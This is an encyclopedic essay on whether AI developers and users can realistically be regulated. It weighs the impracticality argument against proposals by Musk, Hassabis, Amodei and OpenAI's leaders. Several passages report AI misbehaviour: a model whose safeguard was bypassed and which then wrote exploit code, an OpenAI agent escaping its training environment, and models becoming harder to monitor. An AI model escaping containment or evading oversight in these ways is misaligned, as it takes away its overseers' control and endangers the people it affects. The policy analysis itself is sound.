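# Can AI be regulated? The case that rules for developers and users are impractical, and the replies to it

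## The question and the argument that regulation is impractical

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of binding and voluntary rules on how people build, sell and use AI systems. The European Union enacted a general AI Act in 2024. California and New York have since passed laws on the developers of the most capable models, and American state legislators introduced some 370 AI-related measures in the first half of 2026, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper. Many people still hold that humans cannot realistically regulate AI, because lawmakers are slow, developers compete, users are numerous and countries distrust one another. Others, Elon Musk among the earliest, have asked governments to oversee AI developers. The dispute is about whether regulation can work, which is a separate question from whether it would do more good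 than harm, though people often confuse the two.

### Who could regulate whom

A developer trains an AI model by running a learning algorithm over a very large amount of data, usually on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or "weights", and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Another company may then deploy the model by building it into a product for others to use, such as a tool for sorting job applications.

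Designer-side regulation means rules for those who build and train AI systems, whether imposed by law or adopted voluntarily by companies. User-side regulation means rules for those who deploy or use them, such as bans on particular uses, identity checks and liability for harm. Turner proposes both in a book chapter on ethical codes for AI. Designers would have a uniform professional system of training and regulation, roughly like the one for doctors, and members of the public who interact with AI would follow a code similar to a driving licence.

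Both kinds of rule bind people. In a 2021 presentation, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called regulating AI itself impossible and regulating the people who develop and use it essential. She argued that regulators can regulate how people build, train, test, deploy and monitor a system, and that the fine detail of how the system works is irrelevant.

The regulator could be the companies themselves, a single government, several governments acting together, or some combination of these. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a combined scheme in which each country would run its own regime of risk assessments and approvals for the largest models, and an international agency resembling the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, would monitor those regimes. Countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

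### What "feasible" means

A rule is feasible if somebody can write it, enforce it and keep it in force well enough to change what developers or users do. Calling regulation "feasible" means little unless the speaker specifies the rule and its aim, and even then the word covers several different tests.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, distinguish three kinds of feasibility in their law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). A proposal is technically feasible when engineers agree on a solution that would carry it out. Institutional feasibility concerns which agency would enforce the rule, whether its staff could check what companies tell them, and how to keep the rule's scope from growing too broad. Political feasibility is the ability of legislators to pass the rule and of regulators to work within political constraints.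 Guha and colleagues mostly leave political feasibility aside, which they flag as an important caveat.

Legislators like the idea of requiring companies to watermark AI-generated output, which means inserting a hidden signal so that other people can recognise it, and China already had such a requirement in 2023. But Guha and colleagues pointed out that experts heavily dispute whether text can be watermarked reliably. Licensing developers would require a dedicated agency and agreed standards for testing models before release, which Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says would take months, if not years, to set up.

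An argument that AI can be regulated can easily establish one kind of feasibility, technical or political, and assume the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates many ways for states to check on each other's AI work. A "high" feasibility rating means there is no known major technological hurdle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. All the ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the paper concedes is very optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes policies that rely on controlling computing hardware for assuming the engineering is feasible without demonstrating it.

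### Four aims

A rule on AI may aim to stop development (a pause is a temporary stop), slow it, make it safer, or make it visible to people outside the company. The number of developers who must comply for a rule to work depends on its aim. A worldwide stop fails if one capable developer carries on, but a disclosure rule gives outsiders some information even if only one company obeys it.

Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, builds his policy proposals on this difference. He would require the leading American laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to make them available in confidence to a designated government body. He thinks this would give the government visibility and some accountability at home but would do nothing to constrain AI development in the rest of the world, and he wants policymakers to admit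 that. Whether the rule is practical therefore depends on what its backers want it to achieve.

Slowing development and making it safer fall in between. A slowdown in one country delays the worldwide frontier only if the leading developers are there and stay there. Safety rules can improve the models of the companies they cover even if other companies ignore them, but how much this helps depends on the danger. Most of the harm from a biased hiring tool goes away if nine in ten employers stop using it, whereas nine careful developers out of ten may not be enough if a single uncontrolled system could endanger everyone.

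### The impracticality argument

The general case against the practicality of AI regulation seldom appears whole. The version here is a reconstruction, which joins claims that different authors make separately:

1. Lawmakers cannot know enough about AI, or act soon enough, to write rules that fit it.
2. Competition keeps developers from restraining themselves, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
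3. Competitors cannot bind one another to slow down together, because each would gain by breaking the agreement and none has the power to enforce it.
4. Users are too numerous to police, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.
5. One state's rules move development to other states, and no state can check whether the others are keeping an agreement.

Therefore, regulating designers and users cannot realistically keep AI safe.

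The argument works by elimination. If lawmakers are ignorant and slow, a national government is a poor regulator. If companies can't restrain themselves, alone or together, self-regulation fails too. The point about users and copies excludes rules for users, and the point about relocation and checking excludes both national rules and treaties. This structure makes the argument look stronger than it is, because an opponent doesn't have to refute all five premises. To answer the argument for a particular aim, it is enough to find one regulator that can achieve that aim by regulating one group.

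If every premise were true, the argument would show that rules are impractical as a way to stop or slow AI development worldwide, or to keep *all* AI safe. It would not show that rules fail to make some AI safer, since a company that stays put and complies may still build better systems than it otherwise would have. It also leaves largely open whether rules can improve visibility, because a company has much less reason to flee a duty to file reports than a duty to halt its work. The premise about lawmakers' ignorance still applies to reporting rules, though. Guha and colleagues warn that some disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and that agencies need technical staff to verify the rest.

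The argument that regulation is impractical often appears alongside arguments about what governments *should* do. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", in which government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) presents his view as one possible response to the difficulty of regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against the belief, which it labels the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country gains security by dropping safety oversight in order to win the AI race. Someone could hold either view and still think regulation is possible. The race with other states is relevant to the impracticality argument only as a reason why governments would fail to agree on rules or keep them.

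### Who has made the argument

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, came close to the general form of this argument in *Accelerating AI*. He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had urged scientists to give up the technologies that could lead to machines with human-level intelligence. Joy called this "relinquishment".

McGinnis thought that trying to give up AI would be futile at every level. The United States would not do so alone, because AI confers military power, and if it did, rogue states would have more reason to pursue the technology. A treaty would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, because a bomb requires large facilities while a researcher could work on AI in a garage. For the same reason, a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents. Joy had suggested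 that scientists swear an oath against dangerous research, but McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments and private industry would tempt or press the rest to break it, and that even sincere scientists could not predict which discoveries would turn out to matter.

He proposed funding "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm humans, through research grants reviewed by other scientists. He preferred grants to legal requirements partly because he thought the government lacked the knowledge to write the requirements. The comparison with the garage is now much weaker for the most capable models, whose training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it still has some force for people who alter or run a model that somebody else has paid to train.

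Other writers have concluded by similar reasoning that safety must be built into the machine. In the undated talk slide *No Self-interest Value for Machines*, Bill Hibbard shares Joy's pessimism about a ban, because "wealth without work will be too tempting", and would have society regulate the values of machines as it regulates cars, food and household chemicals. He therefore rejects the aim of stopping AI but supports a fairly conventional rule for its designers. The Next Web's *We can’t just regulate — we must teach our AIs values* (2019) makes the milder claim that regulation is not enough by itself. Jang's *We can't regulate AI* mentions unnamed futurists who go further and suggest that human regulation of AI may be impossible and that AI should regulate itself, but she is writing to rebut the idea that politicians know too little to act.

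People can work on machine ethics, the study of how to build moral behaviour into AI systems, without being sceptical about regulation. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a paper in that field, lists designers, users and society's regulatory bodies as the evident groups to whom a moral AI system must be transparent and accountable. The forum essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* goes further and advises that, in some scenarios, people who want to prevent human extinction should work on regulation and leave alignment, the task of giving AI the right goals, to industry.

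Koonin's version is the most careful and the narrowest of the recent ones. He accepts that governments can regulate the domestic use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine, and says they already do. He objects to attempts to constrain the development of more capable systems worldwide. A bank must accept supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI laboratory that found its supervisor intolerable could, he writes, "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He also gives a political reason that is not among the five premises. Restraint would deprive the public of better diagnostics, new drugs and larger harvests, so oncologists and farmers would oppose it along with the technology companies, and he doubts that any government could resist them for long.

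Sceptics of regulation disagree about where it fails. Koonin accepts most of the premise about states but rejects the one about users, at least for organisations that deploy AI within a country's borders. McGinnis doubted that a government could stop even its own residents from doing research.

Others accept a premise of the argument but not its conclusion. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, overly strict rules in the United Kingdom alone might deprive its citizens of the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. The paper still proposes tailored duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Winter and Bullock expect effective regulation to be "unusually difficult" even compared with regulating earlier technologies. Most of the literature supports only the claim that regulation is difficult, which is much weaker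 than the claim that it is impractical.

### "The Tragedy of Productivity"

The fullest recent statement of this argument is Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (December 2025), a preliminary working paper that Dasdan, an independent consultant, wrote with the help of AI systems. It sets out to explain two apparent puzzles with one model: why workers still put in long hours although productivity has risen eightfold since 1930, and why AI development speeds up while leading researchers warn of catastrophe. He calls both "structural tragedies" and says that such a tragedy arises when five conditions hold together: (1) there are many independent actors; (2) each can in effect either restrain itself or advance, and advancing harms the others; (3) each does better by advancing, whatever the others do; (4) everyone would be better off if all held back; and (5) nobody can enforce restraint.

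The conditions on payoffs are easy to write down in simplified form. Suppose there are $N$ identical developers, and let $u(R,k)$ and $u(A,k)$ be what one of them gets from restraint and from advancing when $k$ of the others advance. Then

$$u(A,k) > u(R,k) \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \text{but} \qquad u(R,0) > u(A,N-1).$$

The first inequality implies that every developer advances, and the second that they all end up worse off than if none had. All developers advancing is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

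If a regulator can fine any developer that advances, and the fine is larger than $u(A,k) - u(R,k)$ for every $k$, restraint becomes the better choice and the tragedy disappears. So a harmful race that everyone would like to leave is a reason to want a regulator. The case that regulation will fail rests entirely on the condition about enforcement. Dasdan's grounds for that condition are that no world authority exists, that developers can train models covertly and copy them at will, and that people may be unable to tell which capabilities are dangerous until someone has built them.

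He then argues that the usual remedies fail. Self-regulation fails because rivals overtake any company that slows down, and he cites the 2023 open letter that called for a pause but did not bring one about. Treaties fail because compliance can't be verified, and national rules fail because development moves abroad. Limits on computing hardware become less effective as developers learn to train equally good models with less of it, and electricity use is a poor indicator of AI training because data centres do so many other things. He also considers technical safety research insufficient, since companies would race to build even a perfectly obedient AI. That objection applies to McGinnis's friendly AI as much as to any law.

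Dasdan's evidence is weaker than his confident tone suggests. His main empirical test for AI is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both armies went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier international talks on weapons. Warring states are among the least likely parties to accept restraint, so the case is weak evidence about companies under a common government in peacetime. He describes the barriers to entering AI development as low, yet puts the cost of frontier work at hundreds of millions of dollars. He also scores the difficulty of coordination on a "Tragedy Index", where AI scores about 3,981, or about 1,000 if developers discount the risk of extinction, which is near his scores for climate change and bank runs. He leaves validation of the index to future work, so the precision of the larger number is no reason to trust it.

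His model also covers only systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, and it treats restraint as a single package of slower development, thorough testing and waiting for governance. It does not cover a rule that only requires developers to report what they are doing. Dasdan's own claim is weaker than the reconstructed argument. He calls coordination structurally difficult but says explicitly that it is not impossible. He also names observations that would prove him wrong, such as a verifiable voluntary pause of at least twelve months that includes the major developers, or a verified global cap on computing power that nobody breaks.

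Some people who want regulation agree with the sceptics that stopping AI development is impractical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His stated reasons are mostly about desirability: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A halt would also directly hurt his company. Yet he outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. The first three would serve visibility and safety, while the last two would slow development, which requires much more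 of the cooperation that sceptics think is unattainable.

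## Proposals for public oversight, from Musk to the company heads of 2026

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has asked for public oversight of AI developers since at least October 2014, mostly without describing how it should work. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed proposals in 2026, but they disagree about who should set the rules and who should be able to stop a model.

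### What Musk has asked for

At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Musk likened developing AI to "summoning the demon". He said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", to keep people from doing something very foolish, but he did not describe who would provide the oversight.

Musk was more definite in July 2017, when he told the US National Governors Association that AI was "a rare case where we should be proactive in regulation instead of reactive". Ronald Bailey quoted the speech in Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle*. Musk argued that regulators who waited for harm would act too late. He wanted them to tell developers to make sure a system was safe before going ahead, and otherwise to slow down.

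In 2018 Musk proposed that government learn about AI before regulating it. At the South by Southwest festival in March, he asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight". That November he told the journalist Kara Swisher that a government committee should spend a year or two learning about AI and then write rules in consultation with the industry. This partly answers the objection that lawmakers know too little to regulate AI, because Musk accepts that premise and makes learning the regulator's first job. But it would delay any rules by a year or two, which matters more the faster AI improves.

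At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Musk said he wanted a "third-party referee" that could watch what the leading companies were doing and sound the alarm. He admitted he did not know what the fair rules would be. A referee that can only sound the alarm has much less power than the regulator he described in 2017, which could tell a developer to slow down.

In August 2024, Musk backed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. He said it was a tough call but wrote that the state "should probably pass" the bill. The governor vetoed it a month later. Musk's support is the best evidence that he would accept binding rules, since he had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

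Musk's statements in 2026 were shorter and harder to interpret. In June, when the industry called for a regulator, he jokingly proposed naming it "AIAIAI", according to TechCentral. In July he called Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body "a good starting point for discussions". In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing gains in capability so that safety work could keep up, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Parekh (2026) recounted in *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Amodei's essay had proposed outside evaluators inside companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Musk's post leaves unclear which of these he would accept as law.

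On 5 November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rediff (2026) reported that Musk replied "It's a Brave New World", which he may have meant as approval, mockery or neither.

Over these twelve years Musk has fairly consistently called for oversight of the developers of advanced AI. He has described the overseer variously as a regulator, a government committee and an independent referee, with powers ranging from raising the alarm to ordering a slowdown. He has not specified publicly which systems would be covered, what a developer would have to show, who would pay, or how the rules would treat foreign developers and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Whether his proposal is feasible therefore depends on the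 version. A referee who only observes would be fairly easy to set up, but an agency that can halt development would be much harder.

### Musk's conduct as the head of an AI company

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. In 2023, he started xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Critics see an obvious conflict between signing the letter and starting an AI company. Musk explained in July 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build the technology well.

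That explanation is an example of the competition premise in the impracticality argument: somebody who believes AI is dangerous builds it anyway because he expects others to build it if he does not. Musk's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that he is insincere about regulation. It is better evidence that private conviction does not restrain a developer who has rivals. Unlike an appeal to his conscience, a binding rule on all the competitors would change his reason for racing.

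xAI's record on particular rules is mixed. In July 2025 it agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI but turned down the rest of the code, parts of which it considered harmful to innovation. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a law that obliges developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law forced it to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will. In July 2026 it was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, according to TechCentral.

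Musk can reply that none of this contradicts what he asked for, because a referee that inspects a company in confidence does not reveal its secrets to rivals, while a published summary might. That explains the lawsuit, but it does less to explain why xAI stayed out of a voluntary safety group.

His political spending is weaker evidence either way. He spent around $250 million on Republican congressional candidates in 2026, according to Rediff, citing NBC News, while a Republican White House was resisting formal regulation of AI. But he had many possible reasons for supporting them.

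### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's plan came out of the temporary shutdown of two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed them under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic just by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol.

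The episode complicates the claim that governments are too slow. The American government took two models off the market almost at once, using a law written for physical goods. Anthropic could switch the models off because they ran on servers it controlled, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published. The government had no agreed test for whether its decision was right.

In July Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to supply such tests. He took as his pattern the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, who pay for it, under the supervision of a government agency. TechCentral gives the main features:

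- AI companies would fund the body, and the US government would back it.
- Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, beside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.
- It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology, and for deception and other risks from systems that act on their own.
- Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.
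- The rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but not the systems of start-ups and academics.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. He thought companies would take part voluntarily because testing would mark them as important, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

Prestige may well attract a company that expects to pass, but it gives a company with a dangerous model no reason to submit that model. Finra doesn't have this problem, because American law in effect requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and it can fine or expel them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, similarly argued that international bodies that set banking standards worked because countries faced a real penalty for ignoring them, and that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion,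 not a standard".

The plan therefore depends on its second stage, which needs the government. In the summer of 2026, government support looked unlikely. Sriram Krishnan, who had been the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US drug regulator. The voluntary stage would still have some value if it produced tests that a later law could adopt, and it would also improve visibility.

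Industry funding also creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it should restrain. Wheeler warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover". The plan's main protection against this is an independent majority on the board. The R Street Institute, a think tank, was more worried that the government could now use export controls against any company it found inconvenient. Hassabis's body would give companies a published test to point to, but the government would keep that power.

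### Amodei's agency and his five principles

Dario Amodei agreed with the direction of Hassabis's plan, but a month earlier he had asked for a law that would give the government the power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

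The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The second option is quite close to Hassabis's proposal, since both would let private experts do the testing. The main difference is that Hassabis would begin with voluntary review, while Amodei would begin with a legal duty to be tested and a public authority that can refuse approval. Amodei would also limit that authority to the four named risks and protect companies against political favouritism. The June shutdown shows that this protection is sensible.

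Amodei used to favour more limited regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody could say exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, and a law written then might have produced useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He thinks the evidence is now good enough for binding rules, citing chiefly Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier systems could do to computer security. This roughly follows Musk's proposal to gain insight first and then impose oversight, except that disclosure laws provide the insight instead of a committee. Amodei also concedes to the sceptics that early rules would probably have been bad.

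His essay of 30 November went further than the June plan, which applied when a company was about to release a model. Under the essay's five principles, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow a clearly defined procedure.

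Checking models earlier matters because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it, and a release test would have come too late to prevent that. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly faulted the companies' older safety frameworks for concentrating too much on finished models and too little on development, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

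The other extension is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day version.

A little arithmetic shows what such a rule would do. Suppose each generation of models really needs the help of the one before, and that developing a new generation takes $g$ days once that help is available. With a wait of $w$ days, a company can produce at most

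$$\frac{365}{g+w}$$

generations a year. Today $g$ is large, so the wait makes a modest difference, and less still because researchers can carry on with the older model in the meantime. If AI systems took over the work and $g$ shrank to almost nothing, the wait would become the main constraint. A 60-day wait would then allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four. The rule therefore bites hardest in the case Amodei fears most, when AI improves itself faster than people can examine the results.

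The wait would work only if someone could see what a company was doing internally. This is one reason Amodei also wants every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. He compares them to bank supervisors. The law would also need a good definition of "significantly more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count.

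The fifth principle concerns the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, specify the safety and security measures required at each, and block models that reached a threshold without them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests CAISSI, an AI safety body within the US standards institute, as the agency, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposes no specific values for the thresholds. Choosing them is the hardest part of the job, and a sceptic could fairly object that Amodei has assigned the problem to an agency without solving it.

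He adds that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Courts and state legislatures could then still act if the federal agency proved slow or captured by industry.

### The Altman and Brockman statement

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also propose that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold of capability. They think the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

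The statement is more radical than the other proposals in that Altman and Brockman would limit capability itself, whereas Hassabis and Amodei would let a model through if it passed its safety tests. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the right goals, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words) $x_1,\dots,x_N$, a model's perplexity is

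$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score.

Perplexity is attractive for a shared standard because it is a single number and takes fairly little computation. But companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens, and each must keep the text out of its training data. The bigger difficulty is that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This can make a model far better at computer hacking, for example, without making it any better at predicting text. Perplexity would therefore need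 to be used alongside other evaluations, as Altman and Brockman propose.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the two men's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Altman himself called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The two men had been more concrete in 2023. In a text with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, they asked for democratic decisions about the limits of such systems, as The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported, and for an international authority that could inspect and audit the largest projects.

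In September Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said companies should not wait for one. The November statement is therefore best read as a proposal for what developers might agree on among themselves, not as a sign that he no longer wants law. The proposal is open to the objection that competitors cannot bind one another, and the statement itself gives that objection some support. In it, OpenAI complains of making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and says that pausing work in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

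### The designs side by side

| | Hassabis, July 2026 | Amodei, June and November 2026 | Altman and Brockman (OpenAI), November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary at first, then a condition of access to the US market | Federal statute from the start, which states may exceed | None named; shared standards among developers |
| Who tests | A private standards body under US government oversight | A government agency or licensed private testers, plus embedded evaluators | Nobody named |
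| Power to block | None at first; later, a model that fails could not be deployed in the US | Release in the June plan; also training and internal use in the November one | Developers should not pass a threshold without safeguards, but nobody is given power to stop them |
| Foreign and open-weight models | Both included; no means given of compelling foreign developers | Applies to companies at or near the frontier; critics expect it to bind only American ones | Addressed to every frontier developer; no mention of open weights |
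| Funding | The AI companies | No source given in the June list of elements | No source given |

Foreign developers are the hardest problem for all three designs. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers published new flagship models nearly every month of 2026. The United States has some leverage through access to its market, since it could bar American cloud companies from offering a model that failed its tests, but this would do little about a model whose weights people can download and run themselves.

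Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with controls on exporting chips to China and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. He believes the American lead is large enough to allow some caution, though he puts it at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh. If every 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days, two to four waits would use up that lead. The real delay would be shorter because other research would continue, but the United States can't keep slowing its own developers indefinitely unless China slows down too or loses access to chips.

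Other critics think the proposals would require too little of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports Amodei's call for audited risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. He has similar doubts about mandatory tests, because the major companies already test their models and the question is what a bad result would force them to do. The blocking power Amodei proposes would answer that question if an agency dared to use it against one of the country's most valuable companies.

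Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than any of these plans. They have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Under a ban, regulators would not have to set a series of thresholds, but they would still have to identify the threshold for superintelligence. A national ban would also do even less than pacing to restrain developers abroad.

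### The objection that precaution blocks benefits

Bailey's article in Reason was an early reply to Musk, and his objection applies to any rule that makes developers show safety in advance. He thought Musk had endorsed the precautionary principle, which forbids an action when its consequences are uncertain and potentially dangerous. Bailey summarises the principle as "Never do anything for the first time". He accepted that superintelligence might be a danger in the long run, but he saw no reason to slow down the merely competent systems of the near future, which could drive cars, diagnose illnesses and translate languages. He added that researchers were already working on the long-run danger, and that a group at MIT had just found a way to look inside an AI system and see why it made its decisions.

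The disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose a review delays a system by $t$ months, each month of delay costs $B$ in lost benefits, and the review lowers the probability of an irreversible disaster of size $L$ by $\Delta p$. The review is worth having if

$$\Delta p \cdot L > B \cdot t.$$

Bailey was probably right about most of the AI of 2017. A translation program had almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so $\Delta p$ was close to zero and any delay was a waste. Musk argued that $L$ might be enormous and that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The two claims are compatible if the rule covers only systems that might cause a disaster, as Hassabis's and Amodei's proposals do. Hassabis exempts start-ups and academic systems, and his review would take at most 30 days.

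Two of Bailey's reasons are also weaker now. The systems are no longer merely competent. He also expected that developers would soon be able to follow their models' reasoning, and that has not gone as he expected. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

The objection still applies if a review process grows, as drug approval shows it can. By Amodei's figures, a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he wants to loosen those rules so that patients can benefit from AI-assisted research. He would regulate frontier models more strictly and many of their medical uses less strictly. This position is coherent and partly answers Koonin's worry that oncologists and farmers would rebel against restraint, but it relies on regulators keeping the models separate from their medical uses.

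Bailey's argument is strongest if we take Musk's 2017 formula literally. Nobody can ensure that a general-purpose AI system is safe in every use people might find for it, so a regulator who required this would in effect ban such systems. A workable rule has to require less, such as passing specified tests. Someone must then know which tests to specify and update them as the models change.

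## Whether lawmakers can know enough and act in time

Doubts about whether anyone can write good rules early enough are older than modern AI. David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University in England, stated the classic version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

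One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission of the 1900s thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and pollution proved to be far bigger problems, people had built towns and working lives around driving.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to expect to make mistakes and to prefer choices they could easily reverse, rather than conclude that control is hopeless. For AI, this favours keeping models on the developer's servers over publishing their weights, and writing rules that an agency can amend without a new statute.

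### Regulatory lag

Even lawmakers who know what to do may take years to do it. Legal writers call the delay between a change in technology and the rule that addresses it regulatory lag, or "the pacing problem". The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The act became law in 2024, but the EU has since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Passing a law is also only part of the work. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, describe regulation as a series of tasks, from noticing a problem to supervising companies and revising the rules, and they think regulators generally lack the expertise and resources to do all of them alone.

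Some parts of government are slower and less expert than others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) compares legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislators learn about technology mostly from lobbyists and committee hearings, and they have little time for either. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Agencies can hire specialists, while courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. Scherer therefore wanted the legislature to set the goals and an agency to work out the detailed rules.

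The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports this division of labour, since the commerce secretary could act quickly only because Congress had already given his department the power. Lag is a much bigger problem when lawmakers have to create new powers than when officials use existing ones.

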